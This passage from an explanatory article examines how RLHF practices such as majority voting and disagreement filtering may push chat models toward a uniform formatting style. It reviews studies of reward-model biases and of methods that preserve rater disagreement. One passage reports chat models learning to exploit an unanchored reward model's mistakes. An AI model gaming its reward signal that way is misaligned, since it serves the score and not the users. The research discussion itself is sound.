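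A simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to representing mixed tastes. It used 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Each rater followed its group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time, and together the raters produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

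A single reward model trained on all the comparisons correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of new verdicts. The team then sorted the comparisons into three clusters by their text and trained a separate model for each, which raised accuracy to 67.9 per cent. The single model had been right 56.2 per cent of the time in one cluster and about 41 per cent in the other two.

Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups were the same size, so any majority must have come from the clustering. The single model also did no better than guessing on a test set of roughly 240 comparisons, which suggests that it learned almost nothing rather than adopting one group's taste. No person judged any of the answers, and the team did not train a chat model. The simulation does show that pooling conflicting tastes can spoil a reward model even without a majority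 vote or a filter.

### The same taste for every request

*From Lists to Emojis* also tested published models that score or compare responses. Each test pair contained the same response with and without a particular feature, so a model unaffected by the feature would choose the version with it half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Chooses bold | Chooses list | Chooses emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
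| GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Most of them strongly favoured bold text and lists, but ArmoRM was neutral about lists, and Zephyr was neutral about lists and preferred responses without bold. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately, and Zephyr learned from labels based on scores for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. Asking about particular qualities may therefore reduce the effect of layout on the verdict. Correcting one bias can also make another worse. When developers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, the resulting model, OffsetBias, had a stronger preference for lists, up from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

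*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct reward models' preferences for length, bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features inside reward models that detect formatting and carry over from one model to another. One of them responds to bold markers in both a property advert and an announcement about employees of a payments company. The models apparently detect bold text in much the same way whatever the topic, although they differ in how much they rely on it.

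None of these tests changed the user's situation, so a reward model that favors lists on average might still score them lower when the request mentions a smart speaker. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a test called RM-Bench, which rewrites right and wrong answers in plainer and fancier styles to see whether a reward model still scores the right one higher. This exposes a model that rewards layout over correctness, but it can't show whether the layout suits the user. A simple check would be to score the two kettle answers again after adding "I'm listening on a smart speaker" to the question. If the guide with headings still won by the same margin, the reward model would be applying the same formatting preference regardless of the setting.

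### Reward models where tastes differ

Reward models' scores also match people's ratings less well on responses that divide opinion. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. It compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges. The correlation fell substantially where raters disagreed most, and also where people rated the responses as similarly good.

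Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models do worse on these responses because their training data mostly contain clear differences and high agreement. That would fit the effect of filtering, but the study did not vary the training data. Part of the drop would also be expected because correlations shrink when ratings are less spread out. For example, if a reward model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6, keeping only responses whose ratings are half as spread out lowers the correlation to about 0.35, even though the model's errors are no larger. Strong disagreement also makes the average of 25 ratings less precise.

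*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different chat models give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but don't address the results on human ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity on a scale where answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, and treats scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8.

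This scale is also poor at detecting a model's house style. Two answers by the same model to unrelated prompts scored 0.111, compared with 0.109 for two answers by different models. The paper's evidence that models give similar answers therefore doesn't show that chat models share a layout.

### How training turns a lean into a habit

A chat model can usually add a list more easily than it can improve the content of an answer, so training may reward the list first. The effect can be very large. Developers normally penalise the chat model for moving too far from its starting point, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully succeeds, the odds of writing response A instead of response B become

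$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times e^{g/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability and $g$ is A's lead in the reward model's scores.

Suppose the starting model writes the kettle guide half the time and the two plain sentences the other half, and raters prefer the guide by 60 to 40. The table shows how often the trained model would write the guide.

| Labels the reward model learned from | Score gap | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.1 |
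|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 68% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 1.22 | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta$ at 1 and every vote kept, the chat model writes the guide as often as raters choose it. A weaker penalty exaggerates the preference. At 0.1, the chat model almost always writes the guide even if the pipeline has kept every vote. Majority voting and filtering can therefore strengthen a house style, but they aren't necessary for one. (The calculation is only a rough guide, because real training stops early and real answers differ in more than layout.)

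*From Lists to Emojis* tested this step by training chat models with its reward models and counting the lists and bold text in their answers. Llama-3-8B-it, which Meta had already trained to chat, used both often. After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it used them more, and the increase was greater for whichever feature the reward model had learned to favour.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from a model that used less formatting. Methods in which the chat model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score increased formatting more than one round of DPO did. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the repeated version of DPO had added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000.

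However, formatting also increased when the reward model was trained on the data without lists or bold text, even though that model chose lists only 51 per cent of the time and bold text 57.5 per cent. Perhaps the fuller, better answers also happened to have lists, so rewarding good content increased formatting too. If so, removing a format preference from the labels might not remove it from the chat model.

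### Demonstrations and AI-written labels

Chat models also pick up style before any preference training. Developers first train them on example answers written by people or other models. If most of these contain headings and bullets, the model's answers will too. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that this earlier stage has a large effect on alignment in general, though their finding is not about layout.

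Of the two starting models in *From Lists to Emojis*, the one with the weaker tendency to use formatting had been trained on demonstrations but not preferences, while Llama-3-8B-it had been trained on both. This suggests that preference training adds formatting. But different teams built the two models with different demonstrations, so the comparison can't establish which stage matters more.

A developer may also choose a style directly, as published rules on default formats show. The plain text from o3 and o4-mini shows that one company's models don't always share a layout.

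AI-written labels could spread a house style even when they contain no human disagreement to remove. *From Lists to Emojis* found that both people and GPT-4 favour longer responses, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. Winning responses were on average 20 per cent longer than losing ones in human votes from Chatbot Arena, and 36 per cent longer in a large set of GPT-4 verdicts. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not, so a chat model that uses many emojis may have learned from AI-written labels.

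Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model judge still picks a winner when people disagree. They ran the judge on the same groups of pairs they had used to test reward models and counted how often it picked a winner.

| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly declared a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

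On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, but much less often when they rated the pair a tie. Its decisions therefore reflected when people saw little difference between two responses, but not when they disagreed about which one was much better. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner slightly less often for divided pairs overall, but not for strongly divided ones.

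The judge also scored responses to unclear requests higher when they covered several possible meanings (8.48 out of 10 on average) than when they asked the user what they meant (6.94). Users might prefer this too, since covering the possible meanings saves a turn of conversation. But it probably also takes more text and more headings, so training a chat model on such scores would encourage long, divided answers where a short question would do.

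### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to switch one of the four practices on and off and then measure the trained chat model's formatting. Ali and colleagues came closest by training separate chat models on labels produced by five ways of handling disagreement, but they measured toxicity. *From Lists to Emojis* measured formatting, but it deliberately added the formatting preference to the labels.

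Two other studies changed a filter and reported only general quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated people comparing answers and found that DPO worked better after removing the fifth of users who seemed least attentive. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removed low-confidence labels from MultiPref before DPO. On the AlpacaEval 2 test, this slightly lowered the chat model's plain win rate but raised the win rate adjusted for length. Filtering may therefore have made the answers shorter, which would count against the idea that filters encourage longer ones, but win rates measure length only indirectly.

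MultiPref would be a good basis for the missing experiment because it has four separate votes on each pair. A team could prepare several versions of its labels:

- every vote kept
- a majority verdict for each pair
- ties and low-agreement pairs removed
- raters with low agreement removed
- the same number of pairs or raters removed at random

The random removals would show whether any effect comes from having less data. Testing guidelines would require new votes, so the team would randomly give half of a new group of raters guidelines with a rule favouring formatting and the other half the same guidelines without it.

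The team would then train a reward model and a chat model on each version, keeping the starting model, the amount of training and $\beta$ the same. They would repeat each run several times, since two runs on identical labels can also differ. Finally, they would ask each chat model the same questions three ways, with no setting specified, for a screen and for a loudspeaker, and count the words, headings, list items and bold text in the answers.

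If the five-step argument is right, the chat models trained on filtered labels should use more formatting when the request gives no setting, and adapt less to the setting when it gives one. If all the chat models use much the same layout, exaggeration during chat training probably matters more than the filters. Repeating the experiment with a starting model that learned from plain-prose demonstrations would show how much of the style existed before any rater voted.

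## Ways to keep disagreement in the data

A project can keep legitimate disagreement when raters vote, when it publishes the dataset or when it trains the reward model. The voting stage matters most, because if nobody records that two of the five kettle raters pictured someone listening to a voice assistant, no later method can recover this from their votes.

### Asking raters for more than a vote

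The most direct remedy is to describe the user and setting before raters choose. This raised agreement between Malaviya and colleagues' judges by only a few points, but many of the facts they supplied had no bearing on the choice. They also looked separately at pairs in which one response satisfied more of the stated facts than the other. Judges who saw the context agreed on 79 to 82 per cent of these, 9 to 15 points above the figure for all pairs without context. (The paper describes these as human judgements, but the figures without context match those for its model judges, so they may describe models.)

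A few well-chosen facts are therefore probably more useful than a long profile. Malaviya and colleagues' list of commonly missing details includes length, format and expertise, but not whether the user is reading or listening, so a team building a voice product would have to add that.

Raters could also have an "it depends" option that requires them to say who would prefer each response. For the kettle pair, "A for someone reading, B for someone listening" gives the project two usable labels, while a plain tie gives none. Some raters would pick this option to avoid thinking, so the project should check their answers by showing the pair to other raters, telling them which user to consider, and seeing whether they choose as predicted.

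Written reasons take time, so a project may want to ask for them only on some pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests one way to pick those pairs. It tracked how raters read and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. It interprets this rereading as indecision, but a rater weighing what two possible users would want might read the same way, so the behaviour is a good cue to ask for a written reason.

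Repeated items help show which judgments are stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* combined them with pairs of identical responses, which catch annotators who aren't reading.

### Publishing every vote

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call on dataset makers to release each rater's judgment, as NVIDIA did in an update to HelpSteer2. Other researchers can then recombine the judgments or study the disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues did.

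The votes are more useful if each rater has a random code that stays the same across pairs. Suppose 40 per cent of raters prefer the plain sentences about the kettle, and 40 per cent prefer the shorter of two recipes. These could be the same people, which would suggest a consistent preference for brevity, or two groups with no overlap. The totals are the same in both cases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares, so nobody can work out the groups from the shares alone.

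### Vote shares as labels

A project can train on vote shares without changing the reward model. If a share $s$ of raters chose response A, and the model gives A a probability $P$ of winning, the penalty becomes

$$-s\log P-(1-s)\log(1-P)$$

This is smallest when $P=s$, so for the kettle pair the model should learn that 60 per cent of raters prefer the guide.

For a Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to training on every vote with each pair weighted equally, so it has the same weakness. A small score gap can mean either that raters disagree or that they see little difference.

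Halpern and colleagues avoid this by training several reward models. They want the weighted share of models that score A higher to match the share of people who prefer A, a property they call pairwise calibration. For the kettle pair, models with 60 per cent of the weight would score the guide higher, and the rest would score the plain sentences higher. The team trains the models one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left.

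On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice with certainty. That standard is easy to beat, since one Bradley-Terry model that correctly predicted a 60 per cent vote share would also do so. The main advantage of using several models is that each represents a consistent set of preferences. A developer could train a separate chat model on each, then show users several answers or let them pick the version they like.

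### A mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues kept a single reward model but had it predict two numbers for each response: an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

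The first term is the average difference and the second is its variance. The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters judging similar responses alike, and training sets it higher when more raters declared a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each verdict matches the share of raters who chose it.

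This lets the model distinguish two situations that a Bradley-Terry model cannot. Suppose A and B have equal averages and $\rho$ is zero.

| Standard deviation of each response | Tie | Slight preference for A or B | Significant preference for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 24% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 33% | 48% |

In the first row, hardly anyone cares which response they get. In the second, about half of people care a lot, but they disagree about which is better.

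Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model picks the response raters preferred and whether it can detect pairs on which raters were strongly divided, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
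| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicting the chance of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Their method detected divided pairs better than the Bradley-Terry model without losing accuracy. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and the strength of preferences, which may explain its poor accuracy. But a detection score of 0.615 is modest. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair, the model would rank them in the wrong order nearly four times in ten.

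A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of raters score a response 1 and half score it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, remove this restriction with a model that turns random noise into a score through diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Repeating the process many times gives a distribution of scores that can have several peaks. They report that the distribution has more peaks when human raters disagree more.

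### Fixing the scale with anchors

Mean-and-variance models have another problem when the labels record only winners. If the average gap is 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is 2, A wins 69 per cent of the time. A gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 give exactly the same result, so the votes cannot settle how large either number is. (Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs for slight and significant preferences help with this, because they give the scale a unit.)

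Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve the problem by adding two yes-or-no labels to individual responses: whether the response clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chances of clearing the bars $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

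For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 84 per cent of the time and the high bar 16 per cent of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The table compares accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, for models based on Llama-3.2-3B. The anchors here came from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

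| Training data and test | Bradley-Terry with vote shares | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The gains on RewardBench are large, but they may have little to do with disagreement. RewardBench pairs are meant to have a clear winner, and the anchors add a strong model's quality labels, which the other two methods did not have. A fairer comparison would give a Bradley-Terry model the same extra labels.

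The chat models that Fang and colleagues trained with the unanchored mean-and-variance model soon got worse as they learned to exploit its mistakes, while those trained with the anchored models held up well. The team also used a reward model to choose the best of several responses, and penalising responses with high variance improved the results, as scored by another reward model. Penalising variance is sensible when it reflects doubt about quality, but when variance reflects differences in taste, the penalty favours bland responses over ones that some users would love.

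### Wider gaps for agreed pairs

Reward regularisation keeps the single score but changes how far apart training pushes the two responses. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin $m$ to the Bradley-Terry penalty:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}}-m)}}, \qquad m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here $k$ of $n$ votes favour one response. The margin is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0 for an even split and 0.2 for the kettle pair. With a margin of 1, a winner that leads by two points has a penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.13 without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. The method therefore makes the model less confident about contested pairs only relative to agreed ones, because it doesn't pull contested scores together.

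Collecting new human votes would have cost too much, so Padmakumar and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to generate ten votes for each training pair. They tested the resulting reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers, and barely changed (0.802 to 0.799) for prompts with one. The evidence for the improvement is tentative because only 106 of the pairs came from prompts with several correct answers.

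Synthetic votes are also a doubtful substitute for human votes where disagreement matters most. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with human votes on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses in HelpSteer2. On items that strongly divided people, asking a model to state the percentage of votes almost always worked better than sampling repeated votes from it, as Padmakumar and colleagues did. Models trained to reason on problems with a single right answer did worse than ordinary chat models in most comparisons on these items.

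### Telling the reward model who is asking

A chat model can't determine how to respond to a particular person from any of these methods alone. A variance shows that people differ, but the model needs context to determine what each person wants. Pitis and colleagues similarly argue for reward models that take context as an input.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote over 20,000 examples in matched pairs to train a reward model that uses context. Each pair has one request, two responses and two contexts, each of which favors a different response. In one pair, a student wants an essay about pineapple on pizza. A response with nutrition facts and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about the food industry is better for a business competition. Without the context, no reward model can do better than chance on these pairs.

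| Model | No context | Short criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on these examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

These contexts are easier than real ones, because Pitis and colleagues designed them to settle the choice. They also tested real votes from Chatbot Arena, where nobody had recorded the context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the responses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. Accuracy reached 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, but that figure is inflated because the guessed context could reveal the choice. The small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that guessing the context is a poor replacement for asking users about it.

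A user's past choices can also help predict their preferences. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 vote as each of them. The reward model predicted 53 per cent of the votes without a profile, 64 per cent with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, and 76 per cent with one inferred from 32 choices. With the true profile, it predicted 80 per cent. Real people are less consistent than an invented profile, and their preferences may change with the setting. Someone who reads recipes at a desk may want a different kind of answer when asking a question aloud from across the kitchen.

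### What a chat model could do with each record

| Record of the kettle votes | What it shows | What a chat model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The guide won | Give everyone the guide |
| Vote share | 60 per cent chose the guide | Default to the guide, or offer both |
| Mean and variance | Opinions of the responses vary widely | Treat the request as one that divides people |
| Votes with rater codes | Whether the same people favour brevity elsewhere | Learn a returning user's taste from past choices |
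| Votes with context | Readers want the guide and listeners want the plain sentences | Match the answer to the setting, or ask about it |

A chat model can learn from the mean and variance that a question might help, but not which question to ask. With the context, it can ask, "Will you be reading this or listening to it?" A voice assistant wouldn't need to ask, because the software already has that information.

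Asking users about their setting isn't always worth their time. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of users were reading, and matching the answer to the setting raised the share of users who got the answer they preferred from 60 to 88 per cent. If 95 per cent were reading, asking would raise that share only from 86 to 90 per cent, and most people would find the question a nuisance. Deciding whether to ask therefore requires data on how common each setting is among the product's users, which raters can't provide.

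The chat model must also be able to act on the answer. Malaviya and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted less evenly to requests about length and level of detail than to many other kinds of context.

### More raters, more noise and less privacy

Vote shares from a few raters are imprecise. If 60 per cent of all raters would choose the guide, four raters will be unanimous about 16 per cent of the time. A project would need around 96 raters per pair to be reasonably sure of the share to within ten points. A budget of 12,000 votes would cover 3,000 pairs with four raters each but only 125 pairs with 96. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) found a similar problem in one of its datasets, where stable results required very many annotations in each round.

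A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, so it doesn't need a precise vote share for each one. Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting disagreement is cheaper than buying several votes on every pair. A project could use these predictions to decide where to send extra raters, but with detection scores of around 0.6 it would miss many divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the predictions could be used to remove divisive pairs, which would again filter disagreement out of the data.

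Keeping every vote also keeps mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that a two-to-one split may mean that one rater misread the text. If some raters overlook the bleach in a kettle-cleaning guide, the votes will have high variance, but a chat model shouldn't offer users a choice between the safe version and the one with bleach. Votes alone can't distinguish such mistakes from real disagreement, but context and written reasons can help.

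Privacy limits how much a project can publish. Xu and colleagues want information about raters' backgrounds so that researchers can check whether a pool of raters resembles the public and correct for gaps. But a long voting record combined with an age, occupation and town could identify a rater and reveal their political views. When raters disagree about layout, it is usually most useful to know what kind of user each rater had in mind, which reveals much less about the rater.

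Developers who have background information may also be tempted to use people's groups to predict what they want. Suppose that 60 per cent of people over 65 prefer the plain sentences, compared with 40 per cent of younger people. An assistant that chose by age would be wrong for 40 per cent of each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that people within a group can differ substantially and that finer groups leave fewer people in each. They recommend also testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model that produces group differences there is reproducing stereotypes. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that much of the variation in labels may come from individuals' reactions to particular items rather than from raters' characteristics.

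### Keeping variation for its own sake

Xu and colleagues argue that human variation in labels should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values, so a project should preserve disagreement even if doing so doesn't improve its model. They accept that this costs more and that some decisions must have a single outcome. For those decisions, they suggest following the example of a court that rules by majority but publishes the dissenting opinions.

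Ghafouri and colleagues' work gives a reason not to keep every vote, because some votes don't reflect a preference. Keeping all three scores from the person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 doesn't protect that person's values. Xu and colleagues would partly agree, since their definition of human variation excludes mistakes, but they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. A chatbot also shouldn't mirror public opinion at all on some questions. Halpern and colleagues, who want reward models to match the spread of preferences, think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues.

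The case for keeping disagreement in the dataset is stronger than the case for training the chat model on it. Once a project has paid for the votes, storing them costs little, and deleting them prevents anyone from checking later whether a dissenting rater was careless or had a different user in mind. Training on a vote affects everyone who uses the product, so the fact that a rater cast it is not enough reason to train on it.
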